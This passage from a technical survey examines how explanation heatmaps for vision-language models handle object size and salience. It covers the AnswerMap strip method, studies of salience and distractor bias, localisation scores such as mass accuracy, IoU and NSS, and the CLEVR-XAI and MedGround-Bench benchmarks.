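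Other fills also have problems. Blurring leaves some of the content recognisable, so Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, replace regions with generated imagery. However, *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that flaws in such imagery can change a VLM's captions.

### How AnswerMap works

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) avoids fill altogether by showing parts of the image alone. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips. The model sees one strip at a time and has to answer yes or no to whether the thing in the query is present. The method ignores the generated text and uses the model's scores for the first answer token, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, which it converts into a probability, also known as the yes posterior:

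$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The score of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two probabilities:

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Mathematicians call this an outer product. With three strips in each direction, the query "key" might give 0.05, 0.90 and 0.10 for the rows and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05 for the columns. The cell in the middle row and left column then scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and no other cell scores more than 0.09.

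An 8 by 8 AnswerMap takes 16 model runs, compared with 65 for an occlusion map of the same size. With Qwen3-VL-4B on one graphics card, an AnswerMap took 0.4 seconds and an occlusion map took 1.8 seconds. The researchers also ran AnswerMap on GPT-6-sol, a closed model.

A variant combines a 3 by 3 grid with a 5 by 5 grid, which again takes 16 runs. It rescales each map to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two. The grids' borders fall in different places, so the product has 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 bands in each direction, but each strip is still wide enough to contain recognisable things.

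AnswerMap handles size better than occlusion does. A strip with a recognisable key can score as high as one with a recognisable mug, because the score doesn't depend on how much of the picture changed. The mug should score low on a map for "key" unless the model mistakes it for a key or associates the two.

The map can also stay low everywhere when the object is absent. On the POPE benchmark, the model answered yes 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object was not in the picture. When a correct yes was compared with a false one, the correct answer's map had the higher maximum about 83% of the time. This works only with the unscaled map. The two-grid variant rescales the map, which brings back the problem of a hot spot for an absent elephant.

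### Agreement and deletion

*AnswerMap* reports a deletion test, which greys out an eighth of the image, and an agreement test. The agreement test prompts the model to point to an object described in words, then compares that point with the map. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing the point above a random cell, so a random map would score about 0.5.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. RefCOCOg contains descriptions of objects in photographs, TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations. The gradient relevancy method combines attention with gradients.

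| Map | Runs | Agreement on RefCOCOg (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 16 | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| AnswerMap, two grids | 16 | 0.85 | 52.3% | – |
| Occlusion | 65 | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient relevancy | 1 | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 1 | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | – | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention does worse than chance on agreement, which the paper attributes to attention sinks. It had a slight advantage because the researchers chose its best layer using 200 of the 800 test examples. They also ran AnswerMap on a blank image and on the wrong photograph, and agreement fell to 0.50 and 0.48, so the query alone doesn't determine where the map has high values.

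The lead over occlusion in the deletion test is less convincing. With 400 questions, each TextVQA percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On three other models, AnswerMap led by only 0.4 to 0.8 points, which is effectively a tie. That is still a good result, because AnswerMap measures sufficiency while the deletion test measures necessity, and occlusion takes four times as many runs. The comparison did not include RISE.

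In the deletion test, a changed answer doesn't always mean that the original answer depended on the hidden region. The model could answer some of the TextVQA questions correctly even with the whole image removed. Greying out AnswerMap's region still changed 22% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. Lost information can't explain these changes, because the model didn't need the image. The partly covered text probably misled it.

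### Limits of the strips

The agreement test compares the map with the model's own point, which may be wrong. This matters little for Qwen3-VL-4B on RefCOCOg, because its point fell inside the correct box 94.5% of the time. The average location of AnswerMap's scores fell inside the box only 67.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for always choosing the centre of the image, so the map loses much of the location information that the model can output directly. The map did better than the model's own points for Lingshu-7B, a medical model that often failed to give a usable point, with 57.7% correct against 46.7%.

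High agreement also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Pointing to the key and recognising it in a strip both involve finding the key, but only the deletion test involves the answer. A model could do the first two perfectly and still guess the answer "grey".

*AnswerMap* argues that its construction guarantees reliance on the image, because every strip comes with the same question and the model's expectations from language must therefore affect all strips equally. This claim is too strong, because a strip that shows a keyring or a door lock could raise the probability of "yes" through association, even if no key is visible. The map would then depend on the image but highlight the wrong place.

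The outer product works best when the query matches a single region. Suppose one key is in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. The top and bottom rows both get a "yes", as do the left and right columns, so all four corners light up even though two are empty. Combining grids doesn't fix this, because the product still consists of one row profile and one column profile. Two objects in the same row don't cause this problem. A map from GPT-6-sol correctly marked two side-by-side keyboards and nothing between them.

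Thinner strips don't necessarily give a sharper map. On a sample of RefCOCOg, the average standardised map score at the model's point was 1.46 with 6 strips per direction, 1.14 with 8 and 0.22 with 40. Very thin strips leave too little of an object to recognise. This limits the method on small objects, because each cell of an 8 by 8 map covers about three of CLIP's patches.

Showing the model one strip at a time is least suited to relational questions. If a question asks about "the smaller object", a strip that shows only the key gives the model nothing to compare it with. If it asks about "the key to the left of the mug", a horizontal strip may contain both objects, but a vertical strip usually contains only one. AnswerMap changed more answers than the other methods on GQA, which includes questions about relations, but the paper doesn't report results for those questions separately. Hiding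 each object in turn is a more suitable test for comparisons that require both.

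## Whether the model itself relies on conspicuous objects

Most of the causes covered so far can make a heatmap highlight the mug even when the model bases its answer on the key. But a model can also favour large, central or colourful objects itself, and then a heatmap that highlights them is accurate.

### A ceiling fan and a sunlit window

Shen gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL 32B was asked, "What kind of light source is in this room?" The data set's correct answer was the sun, but the model answered that the main light source was a ceiling fan with a built-in light. The heatmap highlighted the fan's light and gave almost no weight to the sunlit window. Shen concludes that a bias toward the most salient object overrode the evidence from the window.

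The map highlighted the fan, a prominent object, more than the window, which was brighter, so if this is salience bias, brightness didn't cause it.

GLIMPSE, the method behind the map, has three steps. In each layer, it combines the gradient-weighted attention of all the heads, favouring heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It then accumulates the results over the layers, weighting each layer by the size of its gradients and by its depth. At the published setting, depth alone gives a layer about seven times the weight of one ten layers earlier. This produces a map $R_t$ for each token $t$ of the answer. Finally, GLIMPSE averages these maps:

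$$R=\sum_t \beta_t R_t,\qquad \beta_t=\frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token, and $a_t$ is the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt.

The final map is an average over the words of the answer, so if the answer names a ceiling fan, the map will probably highlight the fan, whatever made the model choose it. The phrase "light source in this room" suggests a lamp even to someone who hasn't seen the picture. The model may have chosen the fan because it was prominent, or because the phrase made a lamp a likely answer and the picture contained one. A single map can't distinguish these explanations, and it can't rule out that the method missed a contribution from the window. Editing the fan out of the picture and asking again would be more informative.

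Shen's other example of a misled model shows that low heat on an object is also weak evidence that the model gave it too little weight. Asked which sex uses a restroom, the model answered both, "as it includes urinals and sinks". The heat map marked the sinks, and Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinal. But the answer mentions urinals, so the model had apparently recognised them and drawn the wrong conclusion.

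Shen also ran a deletion test on the model's confidence in its own answer. Over the first 30% of patches deleted, the area under the curve was 0.617 for GLIMPSE, 0.723 for raw attention and 0.589 for human attention maps from the same questions (lower is better). The human maps also scored best on the insertion test. So the human maps, though made without access to the model, showed what its answers depended on slightly better than GLIMPSE did. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when a GLIMPSE map highlights something people would consider irrelevant.

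Disagreement with people can still be harmless. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, people focused on the player, while the model's map marked the less conspicuous clay surface and lines. The model answered correctly.

### Removing objects from 307 scenes

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, tested the models' reliance on objects without heatmaps. They removed one object at a time from a photograph and measured how much a model's description of the scene changed, which they call Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS).

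To prepare the images, GPT-4o listed the objects in each scene, a segmentation model outlined them, and the image generator Nano Banana 2 removed them and filled the gaps. Human annotators checked that each object was gone. This left 307 scenes with three to six removable objects each, and 1,306 edited versions. The filled areas can still contain flaws that affect a model.

Each of 19 VLMs described every picture five times. The score of object $o$ is

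$$\text{CSS}(o)=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(d_j),\,e(d'_k)\big)$$

where $d_j$ is a description of the original, $d'_k$ is a description of the edited version, and $e$ turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. With $N=5$, there are 25 pairs of descriptions. If their average cosine similarity is 0.7, the object scores 0.3. An irrelevant object usually scores above zero too, because a model's descriptions of one picture vary in wording.

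The experimenters also collected 16,289 usable descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. They then checked how often a model and a group of people agreed on the object whose removal changed the descriptions most. To measure agreement among people, they compared two groups of about five descriptions each.

| Measure | Models with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
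| Same most important object | 57–65% | 73% |
| Rank correlation over all objects | 0.37–0.51 | 0.58 |

Choosing an object at random would match people's top choice about 25% of the time. Every model did much better than that, but none agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

Wen and colleagues next correlated the scores with each object's area, its closeness to the centre and its low-level salience, which they measured with an older algorithm that detects local contrast but not objects. All three correlations were stronger for the models than for the human participants. The models also gave less importance to people in the scene than the participants did.

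Removing a large object changes almost any description more than removing a small one. A description of the desk loses one of its main items if the mug is removed, but may not change at all if the key is. Anyone who describes scenes sensibly will therefore show some correlation between an object's size and its importance to the description, so the models have to be compared with people. The models' correlation was stronger than the human one for the same pictures and instruction, which is the evidence of bias.

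Size is also the best supported explanation of why some models agreed with people less than others. Models with a larger excess of size bias tended to agree less with people about which object was most important, with a correlation of −0.61 (p = 0.02). The correlations for the other three biases were weaker and not significant. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the researchers tested four explanations on 19 models. Size is also hard to separate from low-level salience. An object's salience score was the highest value inside its outline, and a larger outline is more likely to contain a high value.

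One of their examples, a scene with a white bird and a fishing rod, allows a different explanation. For people, removing the rod changed the scene from fishing equipment to something like a pile of trash. All 19 models differed from people on which object mattered most. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the bird's larger area, but also report that models often inferred the fishing from what remained, or described the rod as if it were still there. If a model can infer the rod from its surroundings, the rod will get a low score even if the model normally uses it. Occlusion had the same problem with the two identical keys on the desk.

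The study leaves out background regions and any object that covers more than 30% of the image. The mug covers 25%, so it would have narrowly qualified.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps agree with the removal scores. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the average rank correlation was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for a method that combines attention with gradients. If these figures are right, the maps tended to rank the objects in reverse. This is strange because the maps were also used to score each object by the highest value inside its outline, which should favour large objects. One caption in the paper defines CSS as the similarity instead of one minus the similarity. If the comparison used that definition, the true correlations would be positive but modest. Either way, a hot spot on a large object in one of these maps is poor evidence that the description depended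 on that object.

The biggest limitation for the present question is that the task required the model to choose what was important. The instruction asked for a one-sentence guess at what was going on, leaving out objects that don't help to explain it. Someone who asks about the key has already made that choice, so a model that mentions the mug first in a free description may make no use of it when the question is about the key.

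### Distractors when the question stays the same

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) kept the question fixed and added objects instead of removing them. They started with 4,050 photographs that each showed one main object and asked four open VLMs to classify that object. An image editor then inserted one to four other objects, and human checkers made sure the main object stayed the same.

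Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew, and larger distractors reduced it more. The target and the question hadn't changed, so this is direct evidence that irrelevant objects can influence an answer and that their size matters.

The effect also depended on what the distractor was. A bird cage in a picture of a vehicle lowered accuracy considerably, because cages are associated with birds. Distractors associated with the right answer, such as a bird cage next to a bird, did little or no harm, but the models may still have relied on them. A model that relied on the cage would also answer "bird", so accuracy can't reveal the reliance. A heatmap that highlights the cage might therefore correctly show what the model relied on, even though the answer is right.

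The models' written reasoning was consistent with this. When there were more distractors, a larger share of the features mentioned there belonged to distractors, and accuracy fell as that share rose. Telling the models to focus on the target object and reason from its features reduced the effect, so a distractor's influence depends partly on the prompt.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave three open VLMs a target image together with irrelevant images. Accuracy dropped even when the models correctly identified the relevant one. By blocking selected attention links in Qwen2.5-VL, they traced part of the interference to the middle layers, where the question's tokens take in content from the irrelevant images. A heatmap of the last token's attention could miss this, because the distracting content would reach that token through the text.

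### Making the wrong word the most visible

Colour and contrast are easier to isolate than size because an experimenter can change them without adding or removing anything. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) did this with text displayed as an image.

Their contrast experiment used 100 questions, each shown with a passage that contained the answer. They printed one wrong word, the decoy, in black and the rest of the text in grey. The decoy was the word in the passage closest in meaning to the correct answer, as measured by CLIP. They made the grey text paler in six steps, from almost black to almost white, and counted how often the model's answer contained the decoy.

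In a separate experiment, they coloured the positive or negative words in short sentences such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". The model had to label the sentence positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The table shows the largest average shifts compared with all-black text.

| Model | Decoy in answer, darkest text | Decoy in answer, palest text | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
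|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 24% | 36% | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 27% | 27% | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 19% | 25% | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4% | 6% | +0.42 | −0.48 |

The first column provides a baseline for the second. With the darkest text, the decoy hardly stood out, yet IDEFICS2 still included it in 24% of its answers, so only the increase of 12 percentage points can come from the change in contrast. LLaVA-Mistral shows no increase, so its 27% is not evidence that salience affects its answers.

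Even the increase for IDEFICS2 has two possible causes, because the decoy became more conspicuous and the rest of the passage became harder to read. A model that can read only one word may use that word without any preference for conspicuous things. IDEFICS2 and both LLaVA models also had trouble with the task, scoring between 0.05 and 0.06 out of 1 for the overlap between their answers and the correct ones. Qwen2-VL, which could read the passages, did better when the correct answer was highlighted and was rarely misled by a highlighted decoy. It scored 0.745 with no word highlighted, 0.828 with the correct answer highlighted, and 0.738 with the decoy highlighted.

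Qwen2-VL was nevertheless the most sensitive to colour by a wide margin. Its labels became more positive when the positive words were green or blue, and more negative when the negative words were red. A model's resistance to a conspicuous decoy therefore doesn't predict its resistance to colour. The colours may affect the labels through meanings of their own rather than by being conspicuous, since Ide and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single word moved CLIP's image vector along a scale from "bad" to "good". The shifts in the table are the largest of 36 colour conditions, so they overstate the typical effect.

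When longer passages had all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Mistral always followed the second half, regardless of colour. Ide and colleagues conclude that position can override colour. The exception was IDEFICS2, which followed the first half 93% of the time but showed a wider range of colour effects than in short sentences (0.78, up from 0.52).

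All four models are fairly old, and black words on a white page are very different from objects on a desk. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary use in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* They tested four VLMs that browse web pages and choose an item to click, such as a laptop or a hotel. They changed only the appearance of the first item on the page and ran each version 50 times.

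A high-contrast background raised the item's click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. For OpenAI's browsing agent, an orange background raised it from 36% to 50%. Enlarging the item also increased clicks, and moving it further down the page reduced them. Text colour had no consistent effect. Blurring the item's photograph had little effect, but blurring the whole item, including its text, reduced clicks substantially. The agents evidently relied on the text as well as the item's prominence, and enlarging the item may have increased clicks by making the text easier to read.

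Coloured backgrounds had the strongest effect on OpenAI's agent, while for UI-TARS, a smaller open model, the five most effective changes were all to the size or style of the font. These results show causal effects on the models' behaviour, so they don't depend on any heatmap. But like free description, the task has no single correct object. An agent that prefers an orange box when several laptops would do may still find the right laptop when the user names it.

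### Models that miss the obvious

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reported that VLMs are poor at spotting an odd one out, which they should be very good at if they were simply drawn to whatever stands out. Its benchmark, SalBench, contains about 2,500 synthetic grids and 2,001 photographs in which one item differs from the rest, for example in colour, size or orientation. The model has to name the kind of difference. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 89.2 out of 100 on the synthetic images but only 47.6 on the photographs.

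These numbers don't fully support the title. When the experimenters gave GPT-4o the coordinates of the odd object in another version of the task, its score on photographs stayed almost the same, at 47.3. If the model had failed because it couldn't find the object, the coordinates should have helped. It probably had more trouble deciding which labels applied, since an object in a photograph can differ in several ways at once.

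The results also varied a lot by feature. On the synthetic images, GPT-4o was right at least 99.8% of the time when the colour difference was moderate or large. For size, its accuracy fell from 93% for the largest differences to 37% for the smallest. The hardest size category included targets that were 0.5 to 1.5 times the area of the other items, and some of those wouldn't be obvious to people either.

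Newer models do better. In *See Further, Think Deeper*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several on an extended version of SalBench in which models must also draw a box around the odd object.

| Model | Naming the difference (F1) | Overlap of the box with the object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.9 | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.5 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.7 | 66.0% |
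| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 48.4% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because the test set mixes 252 photographs with 409 synthetic images. Averaging GPT-4o's two scores in the same proportions gives about 73, so GPT-5's 89.9 is probably a real improvement. GPT-5's bounding boxes were very poor, but this more likely reflects difficulty with coordinates than failure to notice the object, since it could usually name what was different about it.

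Vision-language models can now easily find a conspicuous target in a simple display. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked six model configurations whether a picture contained a red T. When all the other letters were black Ts, every configuration was always right, with up to 32 letters. When the others were red Ls and black Ts, so that neither colour nor shape alone identified the target, GPT-4o fell to chance at 32 letters, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed at 98% accuracy. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, had also found that a target with a unique colour or size "pops out" for advanced models, as it does for people.

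However, these tests measure something different from salience bias. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), which compares people with VLMs, describes a standard theory of human search in which both the salience of objects and knowledge of the target guide attention. Wick's question names the red T, so a correct answer shows that the model can use colour to find what the user asked for, but not whether a red mug would distract the same model from a grey key.

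A model's expectations can also outweigh a strange detail that people would notice. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five VLMs on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17%, and 76% of the answers matched the usual number or expected pattern. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background had encouraged the usual answer. For such a model, a faithful map for "How many legs does this animal have?" might highlight the chicken's head and body, because the model uses them to recognize the animal as a chicken. That map would look like salience bias, but the cause would be the model's prior knowledge.

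### The right region and the wrong answer

Other evidence suggests that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had outlined the relevant part of the image, and compared attention per token inside and outside the outline for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. In the deeper layers, attention per token was higher inside the outline, even when the answer was wrong.

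This agrees with the earlier finding that models can locate text they misread. It also counts against salience as a general explanation of wrong answers, because attention hadn't moved to a more prominent object. Liu and colleagues suggest that expectations from language often override the visual evidence. In one example, the model connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", words that probably often appear together in its training data.

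They then used the attention of the best layers to highlight the relevant region in the image and asked again, which improved accuracy across all four families. The models therefore had the information but had made too little use of it. An attention map from those layers would have shown the right region but poorly explained how the model reached its first answer.

More attention to the target doesn't always correct the model's answer. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that strengthens this attention while the model runs, and lists the cases in which the answer stayed wrong. Some targets were so small that their tokens had already lost the necessary detail. In other cases, the model gave the typical answer, such as red for a fire hydrant or white for a tablecloth. In a third group, the model's initial confidence in a wrong answer was too high for the method to overcome.

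Whether the model appears to focus on the wrong region can also depend on which layer the map comes from. *ConFoThinking* (2026) examines cases in which a VLM drew a box around the wrong region and then answered incorrectly. In the middle layers, attention was more concentrated on the true target than on the boxed region, but in the late layers it could shift to the wrong region. When it did, a map of the late layers would make it seem that the model had never attended to the target, although a map of the middle layers would show that it had.

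GLIMPSE gives the late layers by far the most weight, so this could have happened with the ceiling fan. The middle layers may have attended to the window before the late layers focused on the object the answer was about to name. A separate map for each layer would show whether they did, but only changing the picture could show whether the window influenced the answer.

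## Scoring localisation when objects differ in size

Most measures of localisation depend on how much of the image an object covers, so an explanation map for a key usually scores lower than an equally good map for a mug. Object size can also change which method ranks first on a benchmark, because some methods' scores drop much more than others' when the objects are small.

### Five scores for one map

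The common scores all compare a map with a mask, the set of pixels or patches that belong to the referent. In the earlier desk example, the question is about the key, and the map has values of 6 on each of the key's 4 patches, 2 on each of the mug's 49 and 0.5 on each of the other 143.

The pointing game uses only the map's highest point. It counts a hit if that point lies inside the mask, and a method's score is its share of hits over many images.

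Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two scores that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the mask's share of the map's attribution mass, as worked out earlier for the key. Relevance rank accuracy takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, where $K$ is the size of the mask, and gives the share of them that lie inside it. For a mask $G$,

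$$ \text{rank}=\frac{|\text{top}_K\cap G|}{K}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) requires a threshold. If $B$ is the region above the threshold, IoU is the area that $B$ and $G$ share divided by the total area they cover, $|B\cap G|/|B\cup G|$.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) comes from research on eye movements. It subtracts the map's mean $m$ from every score $s_i$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and averages the results over the places where people looked. With a mask instead of eye movements, it is

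$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\frac{s_i-m}{\sigma}$$

The table applies all five to the key. The last column gives the average result for a map that contains no information.

| Score | Desk map | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit 2% of the time |
| Rank accuracy | 100% | 2% |
| Mass accuracy | 12.4% | 2% |
| IoU, threshold 3 | 100% | at most 2% |
| IoU, threshold 1 | 7.5% | at most 2% |
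| NSS | 5.2 | 0 |

The map scores perfectly on some of these metrics and poorly on others. The mug causes the poor scores because it has half of the map's mass and passes the lower threshold.

Rescaling the map also changes mass accuracy. Squaring every score raises the key's share from 12.4% to 38% but keeps the patches in the same order, so the pointing game and rank accuracy don't change. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one score per pixel, and the ones that squared the values gave the best mass accuracy.

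### Chance levels that match the object's size

As with the flat map earlier, chance is the object's share of the image, so it is 2% for the key and 25% for the mug. A mass accuracy of 12.4% is well above chance for the key, but would be about half the chance level for the mug. The same chance levels apply to IoU, because an uninformative map does best by marking the whole image, which scores the object's share.

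Suppose two maps are equally good. One gives every patch on the key six times the score of every other patch, and the other does the same for patches on the mug.

| Score | Map for the key | Map for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 11% | 67% |
| Mass accuracy divided by chance | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| NSS | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Average score inside divided by average outside | 6 | 6 |

Mass accuracy makes the key's map look much worse than the mug's. Dividing by chance overcorrects, because the result can reach 49 for the key but only 4 for the mug. NSS has a chance level of zero for every object size, but its maximum also falls as the object grows, and both maps already reach that maximum. The ratio in the last row scores the two maps equally, although it depends on which score is set as zero in the map.

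Since all of these corrections have drawbacks, it is safest to report results separately by object size, for example for objects that cover less than 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20% and more than 20% of the image. Each group needs its own chance level. *PCLM*'s average precision on small targets is a partial version of this, since it excludes large objects.

### A blob in the middle of the picture

Objects of interest also tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so a map can score above the flat-map level without using the image. In *Aligned Image-Word Representations Improve Inductive Transfer Across Vision-Language Tasks*, Gupta, Shih and colleagues (2017) compared the attention maps of four question-answering models with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. They shrank all the maps to 14 by 14 cells and computed rank correlations.

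| Map | Correlation with human attention |
|---|---|
| Three earlier models | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Gupta and colleagues' model | 0.48 |
| The same centred blob for every image | 0.53 |
| Another person | 0.62 |

The blob beat every model, but the models did better on questions where human attention had little in common with the blob. Beating the blob on those questions is easy, because the experimenters chose them for its poor fit. They are still the best questions for comparing models with each other, and Gupta and colleagues' model kept its lead on them.

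These models are long obsolete, but always choosing the centre of the image is still a strong baseline, scoring 40.5% in *AnswerMap*. On a benchmark of centred objects, a map would also score higher because of the centre bias in CLIP-type models.

One control for both object size and position is to score each mask against maps made for other images, then compare the result with the score for the map made for its own image. If a method always highlights the centre of the image, the two scores will be about the same.

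### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark to test which attribution methods highlight the object a question asks about. It uses 10,000 rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The software generates each question from a small program. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program filters the objects by size, colour and shape until one is left, and that object's outline becomes the mask. The outlines come from rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour.

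There are 39,761 simple questions like this one, each about a single object. The model was a Relation Network, a small system that predates today's VLMs, and it answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on those correct answers. The table lists eleven because excitation backpropagation, a setting of the method above it, has its own row. The last row is a flat map, for comparison. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which ranked first, works back from the output score, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. "Large" targets cover at least 1,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels.

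| Method | Mass, all targets | Mass, large | Rank, all targets | Rank, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 91% | 72% | 73% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 80% | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 80% | 53% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 80% | 49% | 58% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 76% | 53% | 63% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58% | 83% | 52% | 68% |
| VarGrad | 58% | 80% | 46% | 64% |
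| Plain gradient | 49% | 82% | 34% | 55% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 77% | 31% | 52% |
| Deconvnet | 18% | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 29% | 17% | 55% |
| Flat map | 2.6% | 6–12% | 2.6% | 6–12% |

Object size affects the ranking here. Over all targets, integrated gradients score 22 points higher in mass accuracy than the plain gradient. On large targets, the plain gradient is slightly ahead, so a benchmark with bigger objects would have supported a different choice of method.

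The higher chance level explains only a small part of the gains on large targets. Arras and colleagues point out that small or partly hidden objects also make a question harder, and that scores were generally higher when the model was more confident.

Grad-CAM's poor result is probably also due partly to using a coarse grid on small objects. The network halves the image's resolution four times, which leaves a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small target covers 189.

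The settings also matter a great deal. In tests by Arras and colleagues, integrated gradients reached 71% with the average colour as a baseline but only 27% with black. They chose the best version of each method on the same questions they used for scoring, which favours methods with many settings.

To see where the rest of the heat went, they scored the maps again with a mask of all the objects in the scene. The score for integrated gradients rose from 71% to 97%, so about a quarter of the heat was on other objects and almost none on the background. For LRP, 11% was on other objects. For Grad-CAM, 23% was on other objects and 68% on the background. This comparison helps in studying salience bias because it separates heat on the wrong object from heat on the background.

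A further 100,000 questions involve relations, comparisons or counting, and these have no single correct mask. If a question asks about things of the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider mask adds the objects that match it in size, and a still wider one adds every object that any step of the program returned. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 82% with the narrowest mask to 96% with the mask of all objects, while the flat-map level rose from 5% to 16%. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

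Localisation scoring assumes that the model used the object in question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, where the answer can only come from the object, and the best methods scored about the same as before. They also show a case in which the model called a yellow ball brown. Every method scored zero because the heatmaps highlighted a brown cylinder, but the model had evidently used that cylinder to answer, so the heatmaps were probably faithful.

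Their ranking differs from the results of the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that changing a network's weights takes the test too far from the prediction the map should explain. In their experiment, guided backpropagation can't have been only detecting edges, because about 80% of its heat on objects was on the object in question, which made up about 16% of the objects' total area. The two results are still compatible, because a method can find the right object and also reproduce edges within it, and the networks were different.

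### MedGround-Bench and its three-step filter

In a real photograph or scan, nobody can assume that the model used the marked region. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* therefore tests this for each case before scoring any map. Its benchmark, MedGround-Bench (May 2026), starts with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" A case has to pass three steps:

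1. The model answers correctly.
2. An image editor removes the abnormality inside the box, and the model's answer flips.
3. The editor changes the area outside the box instead, and the answer stays the same.

Most of the excluded cases fail at the second step. Every question is about an abnormality that is present, so a model that always says yes passes the first step. On ImaGenome, one of the three data sets, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed the whole filter. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed. Across six models and three data sets, 1,880 cases passed when the models answered directly, about 5% of the total, and 2,060 passed when they reasoned first.

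In the cases that pass the filter, the boxed region is necessary for the answer, so a low localisation score is better evidence than usual that the map is unfaithful. The model may still use other evidence. The filter also favours local findings. An enlarged heart, for example, is more likely to fail because doctors judge it relative to the width of the chest.

The researchers tested 11 existing attribution methods. They kept the top tenth of each map's non-zero values, drew boxes around the connected areas and compared these with the experts' boxes. The table gives the IoU for direct answers.

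| Method | ImaGenome | PadChest-GR | VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 22.7% | 7.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 16.8% | 10.1% |
| Attention head | 15.9% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 33.0% | 14.9% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome because it marks nearly the whole image. Its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the area marked by experts in all three data sets, and its IoU was almost exactly the share of the boxes' area that was correct. The first row therefore roughly shows how much of the image the findings cover, which is the chance level for IoU. The findings are large in ImaGenome and small in VinDR-CXR.

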